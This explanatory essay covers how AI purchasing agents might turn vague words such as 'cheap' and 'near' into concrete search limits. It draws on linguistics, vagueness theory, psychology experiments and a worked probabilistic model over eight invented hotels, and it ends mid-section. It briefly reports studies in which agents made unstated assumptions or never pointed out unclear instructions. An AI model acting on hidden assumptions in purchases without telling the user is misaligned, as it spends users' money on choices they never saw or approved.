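# Vague words such as "cheap", "nearby" and "soon" in requests to AI purchasing agents

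## What a request for "a cheap hotel near the center" leaves open

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for goods or services and buys them for a user. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, which is full of words like "cheap", "nearby" and "soon". These words indicate a lower price, a shorter distance or an earlier time, but not an exact value. The databases that an agent searches use exact values, so each word has to be converted into a number before the agent pays.

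A user might tell an AI agent, "Book me a cheap hotel near the center." Booking.com lets other companies' software search its hotels, and its guide *Search for accommodation* lists what a search contains. Every search must include dates and guests, and a search around a point also needs a latitude, a longitude and a radius in kilometres. A companion guide, *Filtering and sorting accommodation results*, describes a price filter that takes an inclusive maximum per night in a stated currency. Neither guide lists a field for "cheap" or "near", so the agent needs a maximum price, a maximum distance and coordinates for the center.

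An invented city with eight free rooms makes the difficulty concrete.

| Hotel | Price per night | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| A | €55 | 4.8 km |
| B | €70 | 3.5 km |
| C | €82 | 1.9 km |
| D | €95 | 1.2 km |
| E | €110 | 0.9 km |
| F | €130 | 0.6 km |
| G | €165 | 0.4 km |
| H | €240 | 0.2 km |

The interface also lets software sort hotels by price or by distance, but the agent still needs a number to satisfy both "cheap" and "near". Sorting by price puts A first, almost five kilometres out, and sorting by distance puts H first, at €240. Each ordering satisfies one word of the request and ignores the other, because hotels in this city cost more the closer they are to the center. The number can be a limit on price or distance, or a rate for trading euros against kilometres.

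### Cut-offs, comparison classes and borderline cases

"Cheap" and "near" are gradable words, which means they apply to a greater or lesser degree along a scale. Such words have a bare form ("near the ocean") and a comparative form ("nearer the ocean"). The linguist Christopher Kennedy observes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that for words with a single scale, only the bare form is vague. An agent can tell from the price list that hotel D, at €95, is cheaper than hotel E, at €110, but not whether D is cheap.

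The bare form behaves as if it contained a number that the speaker never uttered. Linguists call this number the threshold or standard and write it θ; a plainer name is the cut-off, the point on the scale where the word starts or stops applying. For a hotel x,

x is cheap if and only if price(x) ≤ θ.

"Cheap", "near" and "soon" pick out small values on their scales, unlike "tall", which requires a height of at least some threshold θ.

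The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares "tall", which leaves the cut-off open, with "taller than 173 cm", which fixes it. A hearer who learns that someone is taller than 173 cm can rule out every lower height, whereas "tall" only makes greater heights more probable, without ruling out any height in particular. An agent that turns "cheap" into "at most €100" therefore replaces the user's instruction with a stricter one, because the filter rules out every hotel above €100 and "cheap" does not.

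θ depends on the comparison class, the set of things against which the word is judged. A €95 room might be cheap for a hotel in a capital city but expensive for a hostel. Linguists disagree about how the class fixes θ. Naming the class does not remove the vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that some people remain neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall even after the speaker has said which group they belong to. A borderline case is something to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Among the eight hotels, A is surely cheap and H surely isn't, while D and E are plausible borderline cases. Further research doesn't help with these, because an agent can know the exact price of D and of every other room in the city and still be unable to determine whether D is cheap.

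### Vague, ambiguous and incomplete requests

A vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. An ambiguous word has several meanings, and an incomplete request leaves out a detail. Purchases supply easy examples:

- "Find me a cheap hotel" is vague.
- "Order me new glasses" is ambiguous, because the user may want spectacles or tumblers.
- "Book me a hotel in Lisbon" is incomplete: every word is clear, but the dates are missing and the search cannot run without them.

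The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates incompleteness with a man who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and says he will visit one of them. His listener fully understands the sentence but still doesn't know where he is going.

One request can have more than one of these faults. "The center" might mean the old market square or the main railway station, and a user who has one of them in mind hasn't said which. If the two are one kilometre apart, hotel C, which is 1.9 km from the square, could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.9 km from the station. Once the user names the square, the agent knows where to measure from, but "near" is still as vague as before.

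Writers on AI do not always distinguish vagueness from ambiguity or missing detail. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, uses the label "vagueness ambiguity" for missing detail. Its example is an instruction that asks for the product of a number's digits but does not specify which digits. In research on robots that follow human instructions, *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) finds that authors often overlook vagueness or treat it as uncertainty or ambiguity. Even the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word has many possible precise readings. It adds, however, that those readings are closely related ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike the two meanings of "bat".

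The distinction matters for a purchasing agent because it affects how the user can answer a question. Someone who asked for glasses knows which kind, and someone who forgot the dates can usually supply them, but someone who asked for a cheap hotel may have no number in mind. In a 1902 definition of "vague", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's own unsettled habits of language, so a better-informed listener would still face it. According to the same entry, a speaker can settle an ambiguity by declaring which meaning was intended, but cannot make a vague word literally mean a sharp limit just by intending it. On that view, a user who answers "under €100" has made a decision on the spot. The agent can work with that answer, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the hidden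 meaning of "cheap" and apply it to the user's next trip.

Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro give speakers more freedom. They hold that one competent speaker may apply a vague word to a borderline case and another may deny that it applies, and neither is at fault. The disagreement makes little difference to the booking, since on both views "cheap" alone is not enough to determine whether D belongs on the list.

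### One euro at a time

The sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows why no sharp cut-off for "cheap" seems right. A hotel at €55 a night is cheap. If a hotel at some price is cheap, then one that costs a euro more is cheap too, since hardly anyone would draw the line between €55 and €56, or between €94 and €95. Applying that principle 185 times leads to the false conclusion that a hotel at €240 is cheap. The original version, attributed to Eubulides of Miletus, concerned grains of sand or wheat. Kennedy notes that the argument works equally well for "near the ocean", with small steps inland.

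Since the starting point is true and the conclusion false, the one-euro principle seems to be wrong. But in standard logic, denying it means accepting that a hotel is cheap at some exact price and not cheap at one euro more. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, accept this. Timothy Williamson, the best known of them, holds that nobody can know where the line is. Many others would rather revise logic than believe in such a line. An agent doesn't have to take a side. It can't find the line whether or not one exists, so somebody has to choose the maximum for the price filter.

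### Why delegation raises the stakes

People who book for themselves rarely need a cut-off. They see C at €82 and E at €110 and decide whether being a kilometre closer is worth €28. They may not know what they are willing to pay until they see what the money buys, and they can change their minds as they compare offers.

An agent that filters results has to choose the limit before it sees them. With a limit of €100, it excludes hotel E, and the user never learns that a room less than a kilometre from the center was available for €10 above the limit. The agent may also pay for the room it chooses, and a mistaken guess about "cheap" can then be expensive to undo. The sample search result in *Search for accommodation* is a non-refundable room with a base price of €1,081.49 and a total price of €1,260.52, about a sixth higher, so the agent also has to decide which price "cheap" refers to.

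The disappearance of hotel E is a small example of a pattern described in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026). When a term has several legitimate interpretations, a large language model (LLM), the type of text-trained system these agents run on, settles on one. This bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean. One of the harms the paper lists is that the model forces borderline cases under a sharp label, hiding the grey zone. The paper is a conceptual analysis, with no measurements, and its examples come from content moderation, hiring and the interpretation of law, where the meaning of a word matters much more than in a hotel search. It also acknowledges that models often have to pick a single interpretation to be useful.

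Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that when a model answers a question with a single best guess, the answer contains hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and errors in those assumptions spread to later decisions. A purchasing agent that makes such an error may pay for the wrong hotel.

There is some evidence that agents with the power to act fail to point out unclear instructions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports five test cases in which the instruction depended on a verb with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of the five. These cases are few and concern ambiguous verbs in tasks other than shopping, so they make it plausible, but do not establish, that an agent would say nothing about "cheap".

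### Two agents, two bookings

If one agent takes "cheap" to mean at most €100 and "near" to mean within 2 km, hotels C and D pass, and the agent books the cheaper one, C. If another agent sets the limits at €120 and 1 km, only E passes, so the agent books it. The second user pays €28 more per night and stays a kilometre closer to the center. Neither agent has misunderstood the request, and it would be hard to call either pair of limits unreasonable.

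More than one hotel may pass the limits, so the result also depends on how the agent chooses among them. The first agent could have booked the nearest hotel that passed, which is D. In a city where price rises steadily toward the center, if an agent books the cheapest hotel within its limits, the distance limit alone determines which hotel that is, and the price limit can only rule it out. Any radius from 1.9 km up to just under 3.5 km leads to C or to no booking. If the agent books the nearest hotel within its limits instead, the price limit determines the hotel and the distance limit can only rule it out, so any price limit from €95 to €109 leads to D or to no booking. The limit that decides the purchase may therefore be one the agent set carelessly.

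Strict limits can also rule out every hotel. No hotel costs €80 or less and is within 1.5 km of the center, so an agent with those limits has to relax one of them. It can raise the price limit to €95 and book D, or widen the radius to 3.5 km and book B, which is €25 cheaper but more than two kilometres farther out.

The agent has three options. It can choose the cut-offs silently, so that the user receives only a confirmation for hotel C. It can choose them and state its assumptions, for instance that it took "cheap" as up to €100 and "near" as within 2 km. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question before it acts. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the behavior of research agents, which search the web and write long reports, into nearly the same three classes. Those agents received incomplete or loosely worded queries and bought nothing. The paper's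 class for silence also covers only agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap, whereas a purchasing agent might notice that "cheap" is vague and still not mention it.

In tests of coding agents, *ClarEval* (2026) found that the most common failure, when the agent had only one turn to respond, was making an assumption without telling the user. For example, an agent told to "clean up" some data may assume that this means deleting the incomplete rows. A stated assumption takes the user a moment to read, and it helps most before payment, while the user can still object. A question takes more of the user's attention and delays the booking, so whether to ask depends on how much the answer could improve the purchase.

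## How a comparison class sets the standard for "cheap"

An agent that chooses a price limit without asking needs a basis for it, and the obvious one is the price of other hotels. Linguists have described how the meaning of words like "cheap" depends on this comparison. Psychologists have tested rules for setting a cut-off from a set of things, mostly with the word "tall". Several of these rules are reasonable, but they give different answers about whether hotels C, D and E are cheap.

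### From a price to a standard

On the standard analysis, a gradable adjective stands for a function that maps each thing to a degree on a scale. "Tall" maps people to heights, and "cheap" maps hotels to prices, so it maps hotel D to €95. A comparative such as "cheaper" requires only two such degrees.

The bare form also needs a standard. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, sets out the version of the analysis that Kennedy published in 2007. A function s takes the adjective's own function, restricted to a comparison class K, and returns a cut-off. For "cheap", this gives

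x is cheap if and only if price(x) ≤ s(price, K).

The right-hand side is the θ of the simpler formula. Kennedy's main requirement on s is that the things the word applies to must "stand out" on the scale in the context of the conversation. This requirement does not settle borderline cases such as D.

Speakers don't pronounce anything that corresponds to s. In "cheaper", the ending "-er" contributes the comparison, but "cheap" has no such ending, so defenders of the analysis assume a silent element. Kennedy admits that no known language has an audible counterpart to this element and finds this "deeply mysterious".

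Older theories start from the bare form and need no silent element. In the early 1970s, David Lewis and Sally McConnell-Ginet proposed that "D is cheaper than E" means that some possible cut-off makes D cheap and E not cheap. Ewan Klein later replaced cut-offs with comparison classes. These theories have trouble with small differences. If two hotels cost €110 and €111, a user can ask for "the cheaper one", but "the cheap one" sounds wrong. Since the comparative is true, these theories must allow a cut-off between the two prices, and it is hard to explain why the bare form can't use it. On the degree analysis, both forms depend on the price, but only the bare form adds a standard that ignores small differences.

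Renate Bartsch and Theo Vennemann proposed early on that the standard is an average or norm of the class. Kennedy objects that an average is too precise. Adding one euro must clearly push a below-average price above the average at some point, whereas the one-euro principle for "cheap" is hard to reject. An agent may still use the average as a working rule, even though "cheap" doesn't mean "below average".

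The noun in the request is only a clue to the comparison class. *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition* (Barner and Snedeker, 2008) describes a $5 watch at a garage sale where everything else costs less than $1. "That watch is expensive" can be true there, but "that is an expensive watch" almost always means expensive for a watch. The request for "a cheap hotel" has the second form, which suggests that hotels are the class. MacFarlane repeats an exception from Kennedy, an expensive BMW that isn't expensive for a BMW because it is the company's least expensive model. Even if hotels are the class, the user might mean hotels in this city or hotels of the kind they usually book.

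Even when the class is settled, the cut-off can still depend on how the request is worded. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples of different sizes on a table. Someone who hears "give me the large one" hands over the largest apple, but someone who hears "give me the four large ones" hands over the largest four. Similarly, "compare the two cheap hotels" would pick out A and B, while "compare the four cheap hotels" would pick out A to D. An agent can treat such details as evidence about the cut-off, but "book me a cheap hotel" contains none.

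### Words with a fixed standard

"Cheap" and "tall" are relative adjectives, so their standard depends on context. Other gradable adjectives are absolute, and their standard sits at an end of the scale. Leffel, Xiang and Kennedy (2016), in *Imprecision is pragmatic*, define "full" without a contextual standard θ. A thing is full if its fullness reaches the maximum. "Empty" works the same way at the other end of the scale. Words like "wet" and "bent" require only some amount of the property. "Free" is the absolute adjective that matters most to a purchasing agent. Breakfast is free if its price is zero, so the agent doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

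The two kinds of word support different inferences. If one line is straighter than another, the second line isn't straight, but if hotel C is cheaper than hotel D, both could be cheap, or neither. People also respond differently to requests that use the two kinds of word. Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Color Adjectives, Standards and Thresholds*, report an earlier experiment by Kristen Syrett and colleagues with pairs of objects. Every adult who was asked for "the long rod" handed over the longer of two rods. When neither of two jars was full, 88% refused a request for "the full one". In a follow-up, refusals fell to 70%, but adults who had handed over the fuller jar volunteered afterwards that they had made a mistake and knew what "full" meant.

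The scale of prices ends at zero, yet "cheap" doesn't mean "free". Hansen and Chemla list other words whose standards vary even though their scales have an end, such as "bald" and "familiar". So an agent can't tell from the scale alone whether a word has a fixed cut-off.

People use absolute words loosely, and may describe a room as full when a few seats are empty. Leffel and colleagues attribute this to a separate allowance, the largest deviation from the maximum that people can ignore in the context. They argue from eye-tracking experiments that listeners handle this allowance differently from the standard of a relative word such as "cheap". Unlike "cheap", "free breakfast" has a literal reading that an agent can fall back on. If the agent insists on a price of exactly zero, at worst it will be too strict.

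### Significantly more than is typical

Kennedy's requirement that cheap things stand out doesn't specify to whom. The philosopher Delia Graff, later known as Delia Graff Fara, made somebody's interests part of the meaning of such words. *Shifting Sands* (Graff, 2000) analyzes "that car is expensive" as the claim that the car costs significantly more than is typical. Whether a difference is significant depends on its size and on what people care about. The €15 difference between D and E may matter to a student but not to a company's finance department.

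She defines "cheap" as not costing significantly more than is typical. Taken literally, this makes even a hotel at the typical price cheap. For "short", she also offers a stricter definition: being significantly shorter than is typical. Suppose €100 is a typical price in the city and €30 is the smallest significant difference. On the literal definition, every hotel under €130 is cheap, which gives A to E. A similar strict definition of "cheap" would admit only hotels at €70 or less, A and B. The stricter version seems closer to ordinary speech, since people do describe prices as neither cheap nor expensive.

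"Typical" can refer to several norms. Graff imagines a visitor who opens a refrigerator before a huge party and exclaims at how much beer it holds. There isn't enough for the party, but there is far more than a refrigerator usually contains. A supermarket with a normal stock of milk for a supermarket still has a lot of milk, because it has more than shoppers will need that day. An aunt who knows her nephew is short for his age may still tell him that he is so tall, because he has grown more than she expected. A hotel can likewise be "cheap" because it costs less than hotels usually do, less than the user expected or less than the user has available.

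Graff also uses interests to explain why nobody can find the cut-off. Two amounts are the same for present purposes when telling them apart isn't worth the effort. Someone making coffee, for example, doesn't stop to replace a few spilled grains. Similarly, when a person compares rooms at €94 and €95, the difference is too small to matter, so either both are cheap or neither is. On this account, a cut-off exists but never falls between the two prices being compared. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticizes this as a solution to the sorites paradox.

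The idea is useful for setting a filter whether or not it solves the paradox. A limit of €94 would keep one of those rooms and drop the other over a difference the user would ignore. An agent can avoid this by placing its limit in a gap between prices. This is easy with the eight hotels, because their prices are all at least €12 apart. A real search with hundreds of results may have no wide gap near the limit.

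### Whose standard counts in a purchase

Graff calls the question of whose interests count "delicate" and mostly sets it aside. MacFarlane thinks this is a serious weakness. On Graff's account, a listener could fairly ask which norm the speaker had in mind and for whose purposes the difference from that norm is significant. The speaker may have no definite answer and can't expect listeners to guess one. "Significantly" is also gradable, so it needs its own cut-off.

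A purchasing agent could apply the market's standard, the user's or its own. The market's standard comes from the prices on offer, so the agent can compute it without knowing anything about the user. The user's standard depends on habits, expectations and budget. Someone who normally pays €60 a night might consider only A cheap, while someone with a travel allowance of €150 might accept E. The agent's own standard would be a default that its developers chose or a tendency it acquired in training.

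The agent's own standard should count least, since the agent neither pays for the room nor stays in it. MacFarlane describes a new worker at an apple-sorting plant who has to put large apples in one crate and the rest in another. A supervisor points out which apples are large. The worker can already see how big each apple is, so he learns from her only where to draw the line. Accepting her judgments means adopting a shared plan for using the word "large". A purchasing agent is in much the same position, because it knows every price and lacks only the user's cutoff for "cheap". If the user mentions that last month's hotel was cheap at €90, the agent learns that the cutoff for a similar trip is at least €90.

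MacFarlane holds that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. If he is right, an undecided user has no hidden limit for the agent to discover. The agent can then sensibly use the market's standard for "cheap", because a user who names no budget has given it little other information. As soon as there is evidence of what this user counts as cheap, the agent should use that instead.

### How children and adults apply "tall"

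An agent that falls back on the market still needs a rule for setting a cut-off from a list of prices. The best evidence on the rules people use comes from experiments on height, so applying it to prices is an extrapolation.

Barner and Snedeker tested 80 four-year-olds in four experiments. They used nine pink cylinders with faces, one to nine inches high, and gave them the invented name "pimwits" so that no child could have learned beforehand what a tall one looked like. Each child put the tall pimwits in a red circle and, in a separate trial, the short ones. In later experiments the researchers added four more objects to the row. The table shows the children's average cutoffs among the cylinders.

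| Objects added to the nine pimwits | Lowest "tall" | Highest "short" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19 in | 3.19 in |
| Four short pimwits | 5.44 in | 2.19 in |
| Four tall pimwits | 8.44 in | 3.69 in |
| Four short objects of another kind, named "tulvers" | 6.89 in | 2.94 in |
| The same four objects, named "pimwits" | 5.69 in | 3.69 in |

Adding short objects called "pimwits" lowered the cut-off for "tall", and adding tall ones raised it. Adding short objects that looked different and had another name did not significantly change the cut-off. When the experimenter called those same objects pimwits, the cut-off fell again. Membership in the comparison class therefore depended on the objects' name, even when they looked different. If adults treat prices the same way, the cut-off for "a cheap hotel" could depend on whether a booking site lists its hostels as hotels.

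The results for "short" were weaker, which matters because "cheap" is also a low-end word. Adding tall pimwits didn't significantly change the children's use of "short", and in the last experiment the cut-off did not fall as predicted. In the first experiment, five of the 16 children did not call even the shortest cylinder short. Barner and Snedeker suggest that many four-year-olds are still learning the word, so adults might well behave differently.

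Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009), in *How Tall Is Tall?*, compared explicit rules. They showed 181 adults sets of rectangles of different heights, one set per person and in shuffled order, and asked which ones were tall. For each rule they measured the average gap between the predicted probability that an item was tall and the share of people who called it tall. A fixed height did worst, with an error of 0.283. A rule that counted a fixed percentage of the items as tall had an error of 0.124. It picked far too many items in some sets and far too few in others, so no single percentage could repair it. Three rules did better, with errors just under 0.1:

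- An item is tall if it is a certain number of standard deviations above the mean.
- An item is tall if it falls within the top part of the range between the shortest and the tallest.
- An item is tall if it probably belongs to the same cluster as the tallest item.

In a second experiment, 107 adults judged six sets designed to distinguish the three rules. The standard-deviation rule failed because its best overall setting classed a middle group of items as certainly tall when people were unsure about them. The range and cluster rules both fitted well, and the data didn't show which was better. The range rule's best overall setting counted the top 29% of the range as tall.

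Turned upside down for "cheap", the range rule becomes

θ = lowest price + 0.29 × (highest price − lowest price).

For the eight hotels, this gives a cutoff of 55 + 0.29 × 185, or about €109, so A to D are cheap and E is about a euro too expensive. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether their best rule, or the same setting, would also work for words such as "short".

The rule also fits the children's results poorly. Adding four short pimwits extends the range downward by only half an inch, which would lower the range rule's cut-off by about 0.15 inches, but the children's cut-off fell by 1.75 inches. They seem to have responded to the number of short objects as well as the height of the shortest. Neither experiment, then, gives an agent a strong reason to adopt the range rule for prices.

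### Differences between people

Under all these rules, a speaker judges things against a cut-off. People may instead compare a thing with typical examples. Someone who pictures a cheap hotel at €60 and an expensive one at €180 would call a room cheap if its price were closer to €60 than to €180, which puts the boundary at €120.

Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, tested both ideas on 98 English speakers. The words were "short" and "tall", "young" and "old", "slow" and "fast", and "cold" and "warm", each with a stated comparison class such as a summer's day in London. Participants first judged 240 examples, half with a slider and half as true or false. They then gave their own cut-off for each word and the values they considered typical. Both models used these numbers to predict the judgments and did well for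 most people, though the cut-off model did slightly better. The researchers compared the models using descriptive statistics and visual inspection, so the difference may not be reliable.

For an agent, the more useful finding is that people could state a cut-off that roughly matched how they used the word. This suggests that a user could meaningfully answer a question about what "cheap" means. But none of the words concerned price, and the participants named their cut-offs after 240 judgments, which may have helped them settle on a number. A user who has not yet looked at any hotels has had no such practice.

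People also differ in when they will accept a relative word at all. Hansen and Chemla showed 42 people pairs of cartoon aliens with requests such as "Please click on the tall alien". Participants could choose either alien or refuse by answering that neither or both were tall. The standard theory predicts that they will always choose the taller one, because the request shifts the standard to a point between the two. For "tall" and "wide" together, 29 people followed this pattern. Another seven refused when both aliens were very small, and six refused for the middle pair as well, accepting only when both were large. Hansen and Chemla conclude that for some people a thing must pass a minimum before "tall" can apply to it, and that this minimum varies from person to person.

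The experiment didn't include price words, partly because "expensive" is hard to draw. If people treat "cheap" similarly, some users who ask for "the cheap one" of G and H would accept G at €165 and others would reply that neither is cheap, so one statistical rule couldn't satisfy both groups.

### Four rules applied to eight hotels

The simplest rules an agent could use give the following results. The last column shows the hotel closest to the center among those that count as cheap.

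| Rule for "cheap" | Cut-off | Cheap hotels | Nearest cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median price | €102.50 | A to D | D |
| Below the mean price | about €118 | A to E | E |
| In the lowest third of the price range | about €117 | A to E | E |
| Among the cheapest quarter of hotels | two hotels | A and B | B |

The mean is higher than the median because H's price of €240 raises it. The mean and the range rule give the same result here only by coincidence. Using 29% of the range instead of a third would exclude E, the only qualifying hotel within a kilometre of the center. The cheapest quarter is the strictest rule and leaves only hotels at least 3.5 km out, so an agent that combined it with a 2 km radius would find none.

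One expensive listing can change the result under some rules but not others. If H raised its price from €240 to €400, the mean would rise to about €138 and F, at €130, would become cheap. The lowest third of the range would extend to €170, which would make G cheap too. The median and the cheapest quarter would stay the same. Hotel prices often include a few very high values, so an agent that uses the mean or the range may set a limit that depends on a hotel the user would never consider.

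The four rules are ways of choosing s when nobody has specified it, not theories of what "cheap" means. The median is perhaps the safest for a first search, because extreme prices have little effect on it and it still leaves the user several options. But when all the prices differ, it classes half of any list with an even number of items as cheap, however similar or high the prices are. Later models are designed to derive s from Bayesian reasoning about why the speaker chose the word.

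### When only luxury hotels are left

Suppose F, G and H are the city's luxury hotels, and on a busy weekend they are the only ones with free rooms. The median of their prices is €165, so only F is below it. The mean is about €178 and the lowest third of the price range ends at about €167, so F and G are cheap by both of these rules. The cheapest quarter of three hotels rounds up to one hotel, F. F is therefore cheap by all four rules at €130, though it failed all four at the same price when the list held eight hotels.

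This happens because the rules compare each hotel only with the others in the list. As long as the prices differ, each rule will classify at least one hotel as cheap. Klein's theory has the same feature, since it requires every comparison class to contain some things the word applies to and some it doesn't. An agent that works this way can never conclude that nothing available is cheap. Yet 13 of Hansen and Chemla's 42 participants refused at least one request for the taller of two small aliens, and a user might likewise reject a €130 room offered as "cheap".

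Whether the new cut-off is a mistake depends on the request. If the user asked for "a cheap luxury hotel", the right comparison class is luxury hotels and F is a good answer. A user who asked for "a cheap hotel" probably had ordinary hotels in mind, and F doesn't become cheap because those have sold out. ("Near the center" may similarly narrow the class to central hotels, which cost more.) The agent can compute the cut-off from the city's usual prices, including those of hotels that are full or removed by another filter, and apply it to the remaining rooms. In this case it would find no cheap hotel, and it should tell the user so before booking F.

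## Inferring the cut-off from the speaker's choice of word

A user who asks for "a cheap hotel near the center" could have left out "cheap", so the choice to include it is evidence about the cut-off. Rules such as the median ignore this evidence because they use only prices. If the cut-off were €240, all eight hotels would be cheap and the word would exclude none of them, so the user would have had little reason to type it. If the cut-off were €55, the word would be very informative but would fit only hotel A. A cut-off somewhere between the two explains the wording better.

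In 2013 Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. It is a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener works out what a speaker meant by considering what else the speaker could have said. The model gives a probability for every possible cut-off, and therefore the probability that each hotel counts as cheap.

### Two listeners and a speaker

The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who already knows the cut-off θ. On hearing an utterance u, this listener rules out every hotel that u doesn't fit:

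L₀(x | u, θ) ∝ P(x) if u is true of hotel x, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the hotel the speaker has in mind. P(x) is its prior probability, or how likely the listener thought x was before hearing anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

A speaker who knows both x and θ then chooses what to say:

S₁(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(x | u, θ) − C(u)]).

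The logarithm measures the utterance's informativeness, which rises with the probability the literal listener would give to the right hotel. C(u) is the penalty for using the utterance, such as the effort of typing an extra word. α measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the speaker almost always chooses the utterance with the best balance of informativeness and penalty.

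Finally, a pragmatic listener hears u without knowing the hotel or the cut-off, and infers both together:

L₁(x, θ | u) ∝ P(x) × P(θ) × S₁(u | x, θ).

P(θ) is the prior probability of a cut-off. Lassiter and Goodman give every cut-off the same prior, so any preference among them must come from the prices and the speaker's choice of words. Summing L₁ over all the hotels gives the probability of each cut-off.

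The model describes statements such as "that hotel is cheap", where the speaker is thinking of a particular hotel. Someone making a request usually hasn't chosen a hotel yet, so an agent that uses the model has to treat the user as describing the hotel they hope to get. None of the experiments below tests this assumption.

### The curve for the eight hotels

Suppose that all eight hotels are equally likely, that the cut-off is equally likely to be any of their prices, and that the user either says "cheap" or doesn't mention price. Not mentioning price fits every hotel and carries no penalty. Let α be 4 and let the penalty for saying "cheap" be ln 2, which is the informativeness gained by halving the number of candidates.

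Hotel D is one of four hotels that count as cheap at a cut-off of €95, so the literal listener gives it a probability of 1/4 after hearing "cheap" and 1/8 after silence. The penalty of ln 2 for using the word halves the 1/4 to 1/8. This makes the two options equally good, so the speaker says "cheap" half the time.

At a cut-off of €110, five hotels are cheap. The word now scores (1/5 × 1/2)⁴ = 0.000100 and silence scores (1/8)⁴ = 0.000244, so the speaker says "cheap" with probability 0.100/0.344, or 0.29. In general, if k hotels are cheap, the speaker uses the word for any one of them with probability

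1 / (1 + (k/4)⁴).

The pragmatic listener doesn't know which of the k hotels the speaker means, so the weight of a cut-off is k times this probability. Dividing each weight by the total, 10.745, gives the probability of that cut-off.

| Cut-off | Cheap hotels (k) | Speaker says "cheap" | Weight | Probability of this cut-off | Probability that a hotel at this price is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
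| €55 (A) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| €70 (B) | 2 | 0.941 | 1.882 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| €82 (C) | 3 | 0.760 | 2.279 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| €95 (D) | 4 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| €110 (E) | 5 | 0.291 | 1.453 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| €130 (F) | 6 | 0.165 | 0.990 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| €165 (G) | 7 | 0.096 | 0.674 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| €240 (H) | 8 | 0.059 | 0.471 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

D is cheap if the cut-off is €95 or more. The weights from that row down add up to 5.588 out of a total of 10.745, so the probability that D is cheap is 0.52. The most likely cut-off is €82, but its probability is only 0.21, so an agent that filtered at €82 would hide a great deal of uncertainty.

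The same calculation gives the price a hearer can expect when someone else calls a hotel cheap. The remark lowers the expected price from about €118, the mean of the list, to about €76, because A and B together have a probability of 0.62.

### Changing α and the cost of the word

Neither α nor the cost has a natural value. The next table repeats the calculation with other settings.

| Hotel | α = 4, cost ln 2 | α = 1, cost ln 2 | α = 10, cost ln 2 | α = 4, cost 0 | α = 4, cost ln 4 |
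|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.33 | <0.01 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| H | 0.04 | 0.17 | <0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A higher α makes the curve steeper. At an utterance cost of ln 2, the word is worth saying only if it at least halves the list. A speaker with α = 10 rarely uses it otherwise, so cut-offs above €95 become very unlikely. A higher utterance cost moves the curve toward lower prices, because a speaker who goes to more trouble must have had more to convey.

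Bennett and Goodman (2015) found some evidence that the effort of using a word affects how people interpret it. In *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, they asked 30 people to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions such as "very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive". They used the length and rarity of 40 such adverbs as measures of effort. Longer and rarer adverbs led to higher guesses, as the model predicts, though these measures explained only about 1.5% of the variation. The finding is also compatible with the ordinary view that each adverb has its own meaning, if the longer and rarer ones happen to be stronger. On either view, an agent should read "extremely cheap" more strictly than "cheap".

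In every column, a cheaper hotel is at least as likely to count as cheap as a more expensive one, which the agent could have worked out from the price list. The model also estimates how quickly that probability falls as the price rises, but this depends heavily on the settings, with D's probability ranging from 0.17 to 0.78.

### The cut-off that works best on average

In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the listener works out the cut-off afresh in each conversation. In *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives* (2014), Qing and Franke proposed that speakers rely on an existing convention. Over time, a community settles on cut-offs that make communication succeed as often as possible, and speakers choose among cut-offs according to how well each one works.

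They score a cut-off by the average probability that a literal listener gives to the right item, if the speaker uses the word whenever it is true and otherwise stays silent. For "cheap", the score is

E(θ) = Σ P(x) × P(x), over hotels with prices above θ,
plus Σ P(x) × L₀(x | "cheap", θ), over hotels with prices at or below θ.

A lower cut-off makes the word more informative but usable less often. The best cut-off depends on the shape of the prior. With eight equally likely hotels, the cheap ones together add 1/8 to the score, however many there are, and each hotel above the cut-off adds another 1/64. The best convention would therefore use the strictest cut-off, €55, and call only hotel A cheap. It scores 15/64, compared with 8/64 for a cut-off of €240.

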